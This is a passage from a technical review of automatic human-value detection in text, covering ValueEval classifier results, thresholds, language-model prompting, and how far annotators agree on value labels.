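| Security: societal | 1.4 | 0.80 | yes | yes | yes |
| Security: personal | −0.6 | 0.35 | yes | no | yes |
| Power: resources | −0.8 | 0.31 | no | no | yes |
| Benevolence: dependability | −1.0 | 0.27 | yes | no | yes |
| Achievement | −2.2 | 0.10 | no | no | no |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier assigns one of the annotators' three labels and no others, for an F1 of 0.50. With 0.2, it assigns all three and one extra, for an F1 of 0.86. The runner-up used 0.2 for every category. Low thresholds suit this task because most values are absent from most texts, and a classifier trained on such data learns to output low probabilities. Researchers can also choose a separate threshold for each value by testing many on texts held out of training.

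An ensemble averages the probabilities of several models, which helps if they make different mistakes. The winner of ValueEval'23 averaged twelve models, made by training two encoders towards two goals on three portions of the data. Fewer models could do about as well. Three of the twelve would have scored slightly higher on their own, and the runner-up reached 0.55 with a single model, against the winner's 0.56.

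A large language model can do the task without any labelled training texts. Mishra and Morren (2024), in *Eric Fromm at Touché*, gave GPT-4o a sentence and one-line definitions of all 19 values, and asked it to name the value that the sentence reflects or answer "neutral". In another version, they asked about one value at a time and added six examples. Three examples expressed the value, and the three that didn't were chosen at random, from a neighbouring value and from an opposite one. A model prompted in this way returns names instead of probabilities, so researchers have no threshold to adjust. They can also fine-tune a language model on labelled texts, but it may then produce labels that don't exist, such as "freedom-dominance-th", which came from one of Mishra and Morren's fine-tuned models.

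### Scores from 2022 to 2024

The 2022 classifier that scored 0.25 on Kiesel and colleagues' 54 values was a fine-tuned BERT. On the 20 categories, it reached 0.34. Labelling every argument with every category scored 0.28, which seems absurdly high for a program that does nothing. But such a program has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share *p* of arguments that have the value. Its F1 is therefore

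F1 = 2p / (1 + p),

which is 0.31 for a category that applies to 18% of arguments, the average in that test. The mean over all 20 categories is a little lower because some are much rarer than others. Random guessing at the correct rate would have an F1 of only *p*, or 0.18.

BERT's score of 0.34 over the 20 categories was only slightly higher than 0.28, and the difference was not statistically significant. Its improvement on the 54 values was significant, but it found only 19% of the labels, and only 40% of those it assigned were correct. Kiesel and colleagues considered this precision clearly too low for practical use. Scores varied widely between values, and BERT reached 0.81 for "have good health".

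The larger ValueEval'23 dataset led to clear improvements in classification. The table compares the best results from the three early tests with those of BERT and of a baseline that assigns every value label to every text.

| Test | Label everything | BERT | Best result at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022: arguments, 54 values | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2022: arguments, 20 categories | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
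| 2023: main arguments, 20 categories | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 2023: Nahj al-Balagha | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 2023: *The New York Times* | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 2024: sentences in English, 19 values | about 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The 2023 figures are slightly high because the organisers averaged precision and recall over all categories before combining them. This method never gives a lower score than averaging each category's F1 score.

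The overall winner in 2023 also did best on the Nahj al-Balagha, but its score fell from 0.56 on the main test set to 0.27 on the *New York Times* arguments. The best system on those arguments prompted a language model with a yes-or-no question about each category. No team had training examples from either source, and Kiesel and colleagues found the results encouraging given how different the texts are. Still, a classifier's published score may be a poor guide to how well it will work on a new kind of text.

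Scores for individual values ranged even more widely. The best score for "universalism: nature" was 0.87, probably because arguments about the environment tend to use the same few words. For stimulation, hedonism, face and humility, no team scored above 0.39.

Scores were lower in ValueEval'24 than in 2023. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) reports a best score of 0.28 on the English translation, and 0.39 and 0.35 for the two best results on the original texts in nine languages. But the task was also much harder, since most arguments in 2023 had at least two values, while half of the sentences in 2024 have none and the average is 0.58. Each of the 19 values therefore occurs in about 3% of sentences on average, and by the formula above, assigning every value to every sentence would score only about 0.06. Relative to that baseline, 0.28 is no worse a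 result than the 0.56 achieved in 2023.

Mishra and Morren's prompts scored much higher on samples in which about half of the sentences expressed the value in question than on the competition's test set. GPT-3.5 with six examples scored 0.63 on the samples but 0.23 on the test set. GPT-4o with definitions fell from 0.48 to 0.25, barely ahead of the organisers' BERT. Mishra and Morren suspected that the two sets had different distributions of values and words. A difference in how often a value occurs can cause a drop this large by itself. Suppose a model finds 70% of the sentences that express a value and wrongly flags 20% of the others. If half of all sentences express the value, its F1 is 0.74. If 3% do, its false alarms outnumber its correct detections nine to one, and its F1 is 0.17.

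### EAVIT: two models share the work

*EAVIT* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reached 0.69 on the ValueEval'23 test arguments by combining a small fine-tuned model with a large prompted one. The researchers had noticed two problems with prompting alone. GPT models given the definitions of all 20 categories at once, about 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), tended to choose values from the beginning and end of the list. When asked about one category at a time, the models answered yes more than 60% of the time, although the true rate was probably around 15%. Asking for reasoning before the answer reduced the rate of yes answers to 40%.

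EAVIT's small model is a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. To prepare its training data, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write a short explanation for every correct label, so that the small model would learn why a label applies. GPT-4o-mini also wrote about 8,000 additional examples, many of them for the rarest values.

The small model then labels each new text five times, with some randomness. The system accepts a value that appears in all five answers and drops one that appears in none. It sends the rest, an average of 3.3 per text, to GPT-4o with definitions of only those values, and GPT-4o makes the final decision.

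The small model scored 0.57 on its own, and GPT-4o scored between 0.52 and 0.58 depending on the prompt. Together they scored much higher, with prompts of about 450 tokens instead of 2,400 or more. This is good evidence that the two kinds of model make different mistakes. It is weaker evidence of progress since the competition, because teams there had at most five attempts at predicting hidden labels, while Zhu and colleagues worked later with a public dataset.

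### What helps on single sentences

Yeste and Rosso tested possible improvements one at a time on the English sentences of ValueEval'24. One was to start with an easier question, whether a sentence expresses any value at all, and look for particular values only if it does. DeBERTa achieved an F1 of 0.74 on this question. Answering yes every time would score 0.67, because half of the sentences express a value.

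Using the answer as a gate also discards some correct labels. If a classifier finds 60% of the sentences about tradition and the gate lets 80% of those through, only 48% are found in the end. A gate can remove false alarms, but it can't recover a value that the classifier missed. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* shows how easily a researcher could overlook this. In distinguishing two broad groups of values, growth and self-protection, a gate seemed to raise the score from 0.58 to 0.77, but only because the higher figure left out all the sentences the gate had rejected. On the full test set, the score was 0.58 with or without the gate. Gates based on the broad groups in Schwartz's theory, which allow a value only if the classifier has also detected its group, gave no reliable improvement either.

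Adjusting the thresholds helped more often. It raised the score for distinguishing social from personal values from 0.41 to 0.57. It can lower the score when a group is rare, because a handful of sentences then determines the threshold. For openness to change against conservation, the basic model's score fell from 0.42 to 0.38. Small ensembles improved scores modestly, for example from 0.286 to 0.303 on the growth values, and statistical tests supported the gain in three of the eight groups of values. Each model was trained only once, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be due to chance.

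#### Thresholds and counts

Social scientists often care less about any one sentence than about how often a value occurs. The classifier's threshold affects this count in a way that macro F1 does not measure. In Yeste and Rosso's experiments, a threshold of 0.5 undercounted value mentions by 39%, while the threshold with the best macro F1 on held-out texts overcounted them by 28%. Setting a separate threshold for each value, so that the classifier assigned it as often as the annotators did, brought the corpus total within 1% of the correct figure with the same macro F1.

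A correct total still does not guarantee correct comparisons. Yeste and Rosso give the example of a value that occurs in 14% of sentences in party manifestos and 6% in news. If a classifier finds half of these sentences and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it reports 11.3% and 7.7%. The average is nearly right, but a difference of 8 points has shrunk to 3.6. In general, if the classifier makes errors at the same rates in both groups,

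reported difference = (share of true cases found − share of other cases wrongly flagged) × true difference.

In practice, a classifier's error rates vary between groups, so its counts can also exaggerate or reverse a difference between them. Annotators found the value stimulation more often in manifestos than in news, by 4.8 points. With the main classifier, which was tuned for macro F1, the difference was 8.5 points, while Gemma-2-9B, a small language model, labeled stimulation more often in news. Such errors are a serious problem for studies that compare communities or newspapers by counting labels. Yeste and Rosso propose having people annotate some documents from every group and using those annotations to correct the estimates. For the clearest differences between languages, about 20 annotated documents per group were enough to improve on plain counts.

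#### Context, size and definitions

A sentence may not contain enough information to identify its value, but the rest of the document might help. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested this along with two other likely improvements, a larger model and explicit guidance about values. To provide the guidance, a search program added to each input the two most relevant of 58 short passages that define the values or explain how neighbouring ones differ.

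The smaller of two DeBERTa models scored 0.260 with the sentence alone, 0.285 with the document added, and 0.314 with the document and the passages added. The larger DeBERTa did no better overall. Three language models that received definitions but no training examples scored lower, and adding the whole document usually lowered their scores. The best of the three reached 0.241. The largest had 123 billion parameters, compared with 184 million for the smaller DeBERTa.

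The passages helped every model, but not always because they were relevant. When Yeste and Rosso retrained DeBERTa with randomly chosen passages, it scored 0.311, almost as high as with relevant ones. DeBERTa apparently benefited from seeing the definitions repeatedly during training, regardless of which sentence they accompanied. For Gemma 3, the one language model they tested with random passages, relevant passages helped but random ones made little difference.

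Even these gains are the net result of many improvements and many new errors. Adding the document changed the labels for about half of all sentences. Of those, 25% became exactly right and 18% stopped being right. In one article, a minister argued that the country needs immigration to sustain its standard of living. DeBERTa labeled the sentence "benevolence: caring" when given it alone, but corrected this to "security: societal" when also given the document and two passages about that value. In the same article, the passages led it to add "security: societal" to another sentence, which the annotators had labeled only "conformity: rules".

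The comparison with DeBERTa also puts the language models at a disadvantage, because DeBERTa had trained on almost 45,000 sentences from the same corpus, labelled by the same teams, and so could learn the teams' labelling habits as well as the values. Yeste and Rosso describe the language models' scores as a lower bound, since examples or fine-tuning might raise them.

#### Using the shape of the circle

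The classifiers so far decide on each value separately and ignore that some values are neighbours on Schwartz's circle and others are opposites. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, added this information after the classifier had produced its probabilities. Their program chooses the set of labels *S* with the highest total of

Σ<sub>k in S</sub> [logit(p<sub>k</sub>) − logit(τ<sub>k</sub>)] + Σ<sub>pairs in S</sub> W<sub>ij</sub>,

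where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). The first sum measures how far each value is above its threshold. The second gives a bonus of up to 0.1 for every pair of values within two steps of each other on the circle, and a penalty of 0.2 for every pair at least eight steps apart. If power: dominance is already in the set, for instance, universalism: concern with a threshold of 0.30 now needs a probability of about 0.34. Opposed values can still appear together, but only on slightly stronger evidence.

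This changed the labels of about 2.5% of sentences. In one case, the annotators had chosen only power: dominance, and the program removed two false labels from the far side of the circle, benevolence: dependability and universalism: concern. Macro F1 rose from 0.2934 to 0.2943, well within the variation between training runs. The sets of labels fit the circle somewhat better, but not when Yeste and Rosso put the values in random order, so the theory contains some information that the classifier lacked. It is less clear whether a better fit is desirable, because writers do appeal to opposed values and the gain in accuracy is negligible so far.

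### Which values do language models confuse?

Macro F1 doesn't show which wrong value a model chooses. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, using 21 runs of different language models on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten original values. The models were given only the names of the values and had to rank the three that best fit each text. Their first choice was correct 68% of the time, and the correct value was among the three 89% of the time. Gemma-4-26B did best, with 86% of its first choices correct, followed by Qwen3.6-27B with 81%.

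About half of the errors were between neighbours on the circle, twice as many as expected if each model had distributed its wrong answers at random. Eight confusions recurred across models, and several went mainly in one direction. Models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. They typically misclassified concern for everyone as kindness towards particular people, following a rule as seeking safety, and keeping up an inherited custom as obedience. By contrast, they confused stimulation and hedonism in both directions.

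Such errors do not cancel out when someone adds up labels to describe a person or a community. Across all models, the totals overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3 points. An analyst cannot apply one standard correction because the models' errors differ so much. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while Gemma-4-26B made most of the common confusions relatively rarely.

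These accuracies are much higher than the F1 scores on ValueEval'24, but the test was easier in almost every respect. Each text had exactly one correct value, and all ten values were equally common. The texts were also unusually clear examples. Chetvergov and colleagues had two language models, ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini, label 43,165 candidates, kept the third that both models labeled the same way, and chose the highest-scoring texts for each value. None of the studies in this section reports a score for one of the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error better models would remove.

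### Why rare values stay hard

ValueEval'24 has roughly 100 training sentences and 35 test sentences about humility. With so few examples, a fine-tuned model may minimise its training loss by never predicting humility. The organisers' BERT scored 0 on humility, self-direction: thought and conformity: interpersonal. GPT-4o, which doesn't depend on the training examples, scored 0.15, 0.15 and 0.09 on the same three values in Mishra and Morren's test. But it did worse than BERT on some common values, such as power: resources, where it scored 0.09 against BERT's 0.35. A model can learn the guidelines' narrow reading of that value more easily from examples than from a one-line definition.

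In Yeste and Rosso's study of context and definitions, no model reached 0.18 on humility, self-direction: thought or conformity: interpersonal, and the number of examples did not fully explain these low scores. Kiesel and colleagues suggested in 2022 that frequent values may have a more developed vocabulary. People who argue about the environment mention forests and emissions, but no comparable words show that someone wants to avoid upsetting others.

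More examples should still help, and EAVIT's artificial ones did seem to improve its results on infrequent values. But F1 can be low for a rare value even when a classifier makes few errors. For example, a classifier that finds every sentence about humility and wrongly flags just 1% of the others would have an F1 of about 0.3.

### The ceiling on the scores

All of these scores treat one set of labels as correct, although the people who made them often disagreed. For the ValueEval'24 corpus, Yeste and Rosso cite an agreement of 0.486 before the curators settled the final labels, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This makes it possible to estimate how one annotator would score if we treated another's labels as correct. If both assign a value to the same share *p* of sentences, and their agreement is α, the F1 is approximately

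p + α(1 − p).

For a value that appears in 3% of sentences, this comes to 0.50. The estimate is rough because agreement differs between values and languages, and the curated labels are probably more consistent than any one annotator's. But it suggests that the realistic maximum is well below 1, and that the best scores of 0.3 to 0.4 should be compared with that maximum.

The final labels are also incomplete by design, since the curators kept only the dominant values of each sentence. A classifier therefore loses precision when it correctly detects a secondary value. This probably disadvantages prompted language models in particular. In Yeste and Rosso's test of the circle, Qwen2.5-72B assigned between 1.1 and 1.5 values per sentence, at least about twice as many as the annotators, and some of the extra values may have been reasonable.

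*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier in which GPT-4.1-mini detects the values in a text and GPT-4.1 then decides whether the text endorses each one, discourages it or is neutral. On 240 examples, the classifier's agreement with human annotators was about 0.62, corrected for chance. Two humans reached 0.75 on whether a value was present. These two figures may not measure quite the same decision, but they suggest the classifier is closer to human performance than an F1 of 0.25 or 0.3 would suggest on its own.

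A model can match reference labels more often than people do without being a better judge of values. Chetvergov and colleagues had twelve people label their Russian texts, two per text, and the two chose the same value only 62% of the time. Individual annotators matched the reference label 78% of the time, and Gemma-4-26B did so 86% of the time. But the reference labels came from two language models, which had also determined which texts were in the test. Gemma's higher score may partly reflect tendencies that language models share, and this kind of test can't separate those tendencies from a better understanding of the text.

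## How far do people agree on the values in a text?

Counting how often two annotators give the same answer can be a misleading measure of agreement on value labels, just as plain accuracy can mislead, because most answers are "no". Two people who answered "no" to humility for every sentence in the ValueEval'24 corpus would agree every time, even without reading the sentences.

### Correcting for chance

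Researchers therefore usually report how far agreement exceeds the level that chance would produce. The best-known measure is kappa:

κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

P<sub>o</sub> is the share of pairs of answers that match. P<sub>e</sub> is the share that would match if the annotators gave each answer as often as they actually do, but without regard to the text. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for anything lower. Cohen's kappa is for two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa is for three or more. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D<sub>o</sub>/D<sub>e</sub>, where D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. It is usually close to kappa and also works when some answers are missing.

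Raw and corrected figures can differ enormously. For *Value Kaleidoscope*, three crowdworkers judged whether each of 698 values, rights and duties was relevant to a situation. Any two of them gave the same answer 90.3% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.073. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement behind these figures:

P<sub>e</sub> = (P<sub>o</sub> − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.903 − 0.073) / (1 − 0.073) ≈ 0.895

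Chance alone would make about 895 of every 1,000 pairs of answers match, and 903 did. If the only options were relevant and irrelevant, about 94.5% of all answers must have been the same one, presumably "relevant". Two people who each give that answer at random 94.5% of the time will agree on roughly nine items in ten.

Raw agreement is the probability that a second person would give the same answer as the first, so it helps in deciding whether most entries in a dataset are acceptable. Kappa measures whether people pick out the same exceptions, and here they barely did. The pattern is even clearer among the crowdworkers who checked GPT-4's entries for the same dataset. Individually, they approved 97% of the entries. If each had rejected 3% at random, all three would have approved 0.97³, or 91%, which is the share they did approve. Kappa was 0.04. The researchers fairly attribute this to the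 skewed data, but it also means that the crowdworkers hardly agreed on which entries were bad.

Percent agreement and kappa can rank tasks in opposite orders. When the crowdworkers judged whether a value had been correctly marked as supporting or opposing an action, they agreed on 86.0% of pairs, less than for relevance, but kappa was higher, at 0.345, because their answers were more varied.

Rare labels cause the same difficulty outside research on values. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes four text-labelling tasks in which fewer than 14% of labels were positive. Raw agreement was above 85% in all four, yet alpha was below 0.45. Each task had only 100 texts, so changing a single label could shift alpha substantially. If all annotators give the same single label to every text, kappa is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

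Correcting for chance agreement makes little difference when there are many equally common labels. In Chetvergov and colleagues' study, two people labelled each Russian text with one of ten values. Chance agreement was therefore about 10%, and a raw agreement of 62% gave a kappa of 0.58.

### From poor agreement to 0.81

Pretnar Žagar's *Agree to Disagree* describes one of the less successful attempts, part of a research project on how people connect values with automation and AI. Project members listed 67 values and asked colleagues to label 140 parliamentary speeches in seven languages, using only the sentences that mentioned AI. Annotators could give each speech up to three values, answer "none", or ask for more context. Only the Finnish and Slovenian speeches, 20 of each, had more than one annotator. Cohen's kappa was above 0.2 for the Finnish set, which is fair agreement by a common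 convention. All the other coefficients showed poor agreement.

Pretnar Žagar offers four explanations. The first is the length of the list. Annotators could choose up to three of 67 values, which allows 50,184 different answers, so two people choosing at random would match exactly about 0.002% of the time. Length can't be the only reason, since kappa and alpha already allow for chance and the researchers also gave credit for partial overlap. A long list probably reduces agreement more by including values with similar meanings, which is the second explanation. One annotator may choose "compassion" where another chooses "empathy". Pretnar Žagar adds in *Poking the LLMs* that the list included safety and liberty but not security and freedom, so an annotator who thought of security had to decide whether safety was close enough.

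The third explanation is that people differ in how readily they assign any label. One annotator abstained on 7 of 20 speeches, and another found values in most of those seven. Finally, the annotators disagreed about whose values to label. In one speech, the British MP Kemi Badenoch said that many colleagues saw driverless cars as a threat to their hobby, but she hated driving and wanted the time for better things. Her values might be progress, efficiency and convenience, while her colleagues' might be autonomy and safety. Either side could value independence, whether from AI or because of it.

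At the other extreme, *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* reports a kappa of 0.81 between two annotators. They labelled 240 texts written by GPT-4o, mostly advice on personal dilemmas, marking each of Schwartz's ten values as absent, discouraged, neutral or endorsed. For whether a value was present at all, the paper gives a kappa of 0.75 in the main text and 0.81 in an appendix. Even the lower figure is unusually high for this kind of work.

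Three other studies found agreement between these extremes or below them. In *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data* (Milkova and Rudnev, 2026), people labelled posts from VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, under three sets of instructions. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (2026), six specialists, including anthropologists and economists, identified the most prominent values in 12 interviews with people from China about their hopes and anxieties. In *Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025), five annotators labelled 50 comments on energy policy from residents of Súdwest-Fryslân, the Dutch municipality also featured in the Axies study.

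| Study | Texts | Choice of values | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* | GPT-4o's advice and reasoning | Presence and stance for 10 values | 2 | κ = 0.81 |
| Milkova and Rudnev | Russian posts | All 10 values considered together | 3 experts | κ = 0.60 |
| Milkova and Rudnev | Russian posts | Whether any value is present | 3 experts; 3 crowdworkers | κ = 0.53; 0.44 |
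| Kiesel and colleagues | Arguments | Yes or no for each of 54 values | 3 crowdworkers | α = 0.49 |
| Scharfbillig and colleagues | News and manifestos | 19 values, for marked passages | Usually 2 experts | α = 0.49 |
| *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* | Interviews | Most prominent of 58 values, converted to 10 | 6 experts | α = 0.39 |
| Milkova and Rudnev | Russian posts | One value at a time, 10 in all | 3 experts | mean κ = 0.30 |
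| Pretnar Žagar | Parliamentary speeches | Up to 3 of 67 values | Colleagues | Finnish κ above 0.2; the rest poor |
| Dobrinoiu and colleagues | Comments on energy policy | 54 values, grouped into 20 | 5 | κ = 0.01 |

The order of the rows is only a rough guide, because chance agreement depends on how common each label is and the researchers did not all count disagreements the same way. Scharfbillig and colleagues compared labels only where two annotators had marked largely the same passage. Their 0.49 therefore leaves out disagreement about whether a passage expresses a value, which Kiesel and colleagues' 0.49 includes.

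### What raises or lowers agreement

Using fewer labels raises agreement only modestly. When Scharfbillig and colleagues merged their 19 values into Schwartz's original ten, alpha rose from 0.486 to 0.546. When Milkova and Rudnev merged ten values into the four broad groups of Schwartz's circle, the average kappa per label rose from 0.49 to 0.56. So some disagreements are between neighbouring values and disappear when those values share a label, but most are not between neighbours. Experts reached a kappa of only 0.53 even on the simplest question in the table, whether a post expresses any value at all.

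Agreement also depends on whether annotators judge values separately or together. Kiesel and colleagues thought that judging 54 values at once was hard. Milkova and Rudnev had their experts judge one value at a time to make the task easier, but these experts agreed less than others who considered all ten values together. The average kappa per value was 0.30 for separate judgments and 0.49 for joint ones. The 0.60 in the table pools all the values, so it isn't comparable with the 0.30. For benevolence, kappa was 0.23 when judged separately and 0.75 when judged with the other values. The posts and experts were different, so the format may not explain the entire gap. A plausible reason for its effect is that someone who sees only one value has to decide how much benevolence is enough for a "yes", while someone with the full list can ask which value fits best.

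Forcing annotators to choose exactly one value goes further, since nobody can abstain. It removes disagreements like the one over the seven speeches but can create new ones. Two people who both think a text expresses security and tradition will disagree if one chooses security and the other chooses tradition.

The effect of training on agreement is less clear. Scharfbillig and colleagues' expert annotators studied the same guide, practised on flashcards at four levels of difficulty, then labelled the same speech and compared their answers. They also met throughout the project to discuss difficult cases. Even so, alpha for the 19 values ranged from 0.34 in the German team to 0.68 in the Greek one. It stayed fairly stable within each team, so the later meetings do not seem to have raised it much. The initial training may have helped more, but the researchers have no earlier figure for comparison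 because they first measured agreement about four months into the work. Scharfbillig and colleagues mention a modest advantage of experts over lay people, about 0.1, which is close to the gap between experts and crowdworkers in Milkova and Rudnev's study.

The clearest evidence that annotators agree more on what a text states explicitly comes from Dobrinoiu and colleagues, whose annotators labelled several features of the same 50 comments. Kappa was 0.51 for topic, 0.17 for sentiment, and 0.01 for values. A comment about solar panels usually mentions them, but readers have to infer why the writer wants them. Part of the gap may arise because annotators could choose several values for a comment.

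The agreement of 0.81 in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* was probably also due in part to how explicit the values were in the text. GPT-4o had received definitions of Schwartz's ten values before writing its advice, and the annotators then looked for those same ten values. Residents commenting on an energy plan did not have such a list in mind.

### Five reasons to disagree

A coefficient shows how much annotators disagree but not why. Disagreement has at least five possible causes, and a researcher needs different evidence to detect each.

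*Careless work* causes disagreement on easy texts as well as hard ones. Someone who clicks without reading will also disagree with their own earlier answers if the same text comes up again. Researchers can detect this by repeating items and including some with obvious answers. Kiesel and colleagues rejected 154 pieces of work during their trial round, about 5%, because the annotators had ignored the instructions. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation for Dobrinoiu and colleagues' result, because the same five people agreed reasonably well about topics.

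A consistent annotator can still be wrong. Milkova and Rudnev had GPT-3.5 label each post three times for whether it expressed a value, and the runs agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.95. Against the experts' majority answer, the model and the crowdworkers both had an F1 of 0.65. Across runs, the model tended to find values in advertisements and stock inspirational phrases.

*Unclear definitions* produce disagreements that cluster around particular pairs of labels, such as compassion and empathy. If unclear definitions are the cause, agreement should rise more among annotators who relabel the texts with better definitions than among those who relabel them with the old ones. Kiesel and colleagues found that annotators sometimes confused values despite having descriptions of them, and suggested using the most disputed arguments to train future annotators.

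With an *ambiguous text*, the disagreement comes from the text instead. One sentence in Scharfbillig and colleagues' corpus says that a change to the licensing rules will put more qualified drivers behind the wheel and get children to school safely. One annotator chose universalism: concern, and the other chose security: societal. Researchers could show each annotator the other's label and ask whether it also fits. If both say yes, they understand the sentence the same way and disagreed only because they had to put one value first. If they say no, showing them more of the surrounding article may settle the disagreement.

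*Different background knowledge* matters when the link between a value and an action varies by place. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite research showing that people in Brazil associate protecting the environment with saving water, while people in the UK associate it with recycling. A British annotator might therefore miss the environmental value in a Brazilian's remark about short showers. Researchers can test for this by telling the annotator about the Brazilian association. If the annotator then changes the label, the original disagreement was not about the value itself.

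The last cause, *different understandings of the value*, is the hardest to establish, because it requires ruling out carelessness, differences in information and unclear text. Milkova and Rudnev's comparison of experts with GPT-4 offers a possible example. The experts consistently placed posts about wanting to be healthy under conservation, because they assumed the posts reflected a fear of illness. GPT-4 placed them under openness to change, apparently treating health as a form of self-improvement. The sentence "I follow a healthy lifestyle" is clear, but two people could easily disagree about it in the same way.

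To show that people differ like this, researchers would need annotators' reasons as well as their labels, and would need to find the same person making the same distinction across many texts. It also helps to know what annotators care about. Epstein and colleagues found that for 8 of 19 values, how strongly people held a value predicted whether they saw it in a post. People who care about achievement, for instance, may understand it differently, or they may just notice it more often.

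### A shared codebook or a shared meaning?

High agreement among trained annotators is good evidence that they are applying the same rules, but weaker evidence that the rules match what other people mean by the value. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* counts advice as showing benevolence only if the welfare of a specific person close to the reader is a central reason for it. General kindness, compromise and polite communication do not count. The paper's definition of hedonism excludes comfort and relief from stress unless enjoyment is the main goal. The researchers arrived at these definitions by repeatedly comparing the annotators' labels with their classifier's to make the labels more consistent.

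If GPT-4o advises someone to talk things over calmly with a difficult neighbour, two annotators who follow this definition will agree that benevolence is absent, and their agreement will raise kappa. Many people who haven't read the definition would call the advice kind and might well see benevolence in it. They would be reading the text correctly and using the word in its ordinary sense.

Training can have the same effect even without narrow definitions. Scharfbillig and colleagues revised or removed flashcards when their team could not settle on an answer, and told annotators to prefer the value a text expresses most directly. Some of the agreement therefore comes from conventions about which of two plausible answers to record. Such conventions are reasonable, since the dataset has to be consistent across nine languages and a classifier could hardly learn from labels that followed no rules.

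Researchers could test how closely a codebook's definitions match the ordinary meanings of the values. They would give the texts that trained annotators had labelled to people outside the team, with the names of the values but no definitions. If these people agreed with one another but not with the annotators, the codebook would have given the value a technical meaning. If they also disagreed among themselves, even after the researchers had ruled out carelessness, ambiguity and missing knowledge, the value would have no single ordinary meaning for the codebook to capture.

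## Should disagreement between annotators be averaged, predicted or personalised?

Suppose six people rate how strongly a post expresses humility on a scale from 0 to 6. Three answer 5 and three answer 0. Averaging gives 2.5, which nobody chose. A program trained to predict the spread of answers would report that half of readers will see humility clearly and half won't see it at all. A personalised program would predict each person's rating, giving 5 for the first three and 0 for the others.

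Averaging cancels out errors in opposite directions and lets researchers compare two newspapers or two language models by one standard. But six people wavering between 2 and 3 would also average 2.5, so researchers can't tell from the average whether the post is mildly humble or divides its readers. Predicting the spread of ratings preserves that difference and doesn't require knowing who will read the post. Personalising requires some information about the reader, but it is the only method that keeps other people's ratings from overriding Bob's own view of the post.

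### Perspectivism and plain error

Predicting the spread of answers and personalising both follow from perspectivism, the view that differences between annotators can be useful information as well as error. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, traces early criticism of the single correct label to a 2015 article by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty. MACE estimates one true label per text, while later methods give each annotator a separate output in the network or represent each annotator as a list of numbers, as they do the text. Some of the newest methods predict the whole distribution of answers.

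Perspectivists can argue that researchers should keep each annotator's answers because some of the differences may matter. This is easy to accept. They can also make the bolder claim that there is often no single correct label, but that requires evidence that the differences aren't mistakes.

Some disagreements between annotators are surely errors. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators were inconsistent with their own earlier answers about 25% of the time. Two people with identical views who were equally inconsistent would also disagree about a quarter of the time, and their disagreement would be uninformative. But *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people chose between chatbot answers. Annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and fewer than 25% of those cases were pure error. That figure may not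 carry over to value labels, because someone who finds tradition in a post about tax rates may have misread it, while someone who prefers a different chatbot answer hasn't made a mistake.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate the sources of error with a model from survey research and psychology. They write the answer that annotator *i* gives to text *j* on occasion *t* as

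Y<sub>ijt</sub> = μ<sub>j</sub> + β<sub>j</sub> + ρ<sub>i</sub> + σ<sub>ijt</sub>,

where μ<sub>j</sub> is the true label, β<sub>j</sub> is the error that a difficult text causes in everyone, ρ<sub>i</sub> is the annotator's stable tendency, and σ<sub>ijt</sub> is a momentary slip. Averaging over many annotators removes most of σ. It removes ρ only if people's tendencies point in different directions, and it leaves β untouched, because a text that misleads everyone also misleads their average.

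Chew and colleagues also consider a version of their model in which the true label differs between annotators, and they offer a diagnostic for which version fits a task better. They tried the diagnostic on judgments of whether one sentence follows from another, so we don't yet know which version would fit value labels. Another reason to have annotators label some texts more than once is that a personal reading and a momentary slip look the same if each person labels each text only once.

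Having annotators label the same texts again won't expose a stable bias, which *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) lists among the causes of systematic disagreement. If Bob thinks humility means low self-esteem, a program that predicts his answers perfectly will reproduce his misunderstanding. It therefore seems wise to follow *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) and not classify disagreement as signal or noise in advance.

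### What 1,079 raters saw in posts from X

Epstein and colleagues collected enough individual answers to test personalisation. In May 2024, they recruited 281 American users of X, who installed a browser extension that copied posts from their feeds. The researchers removed posts that were explicit or hard to understand, and used GPT-4o to find posts likely to express the rarer values. Then 1,079 people in the US each rated 30 posts for Schwartz's 19 values on a scale from 0 to 6. A value counted as expressed whether the post supported or opposed it. The final dataset has 5,211 posts, with a median of six raters each.

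The raters first completed a short training and passed a test on the meaning of the values. To save time, they picked the broad groups of values they thought the post expressed, then rated individual values only within those groups. This may increase disagreement, since skipping a group sets every value in it to zero.

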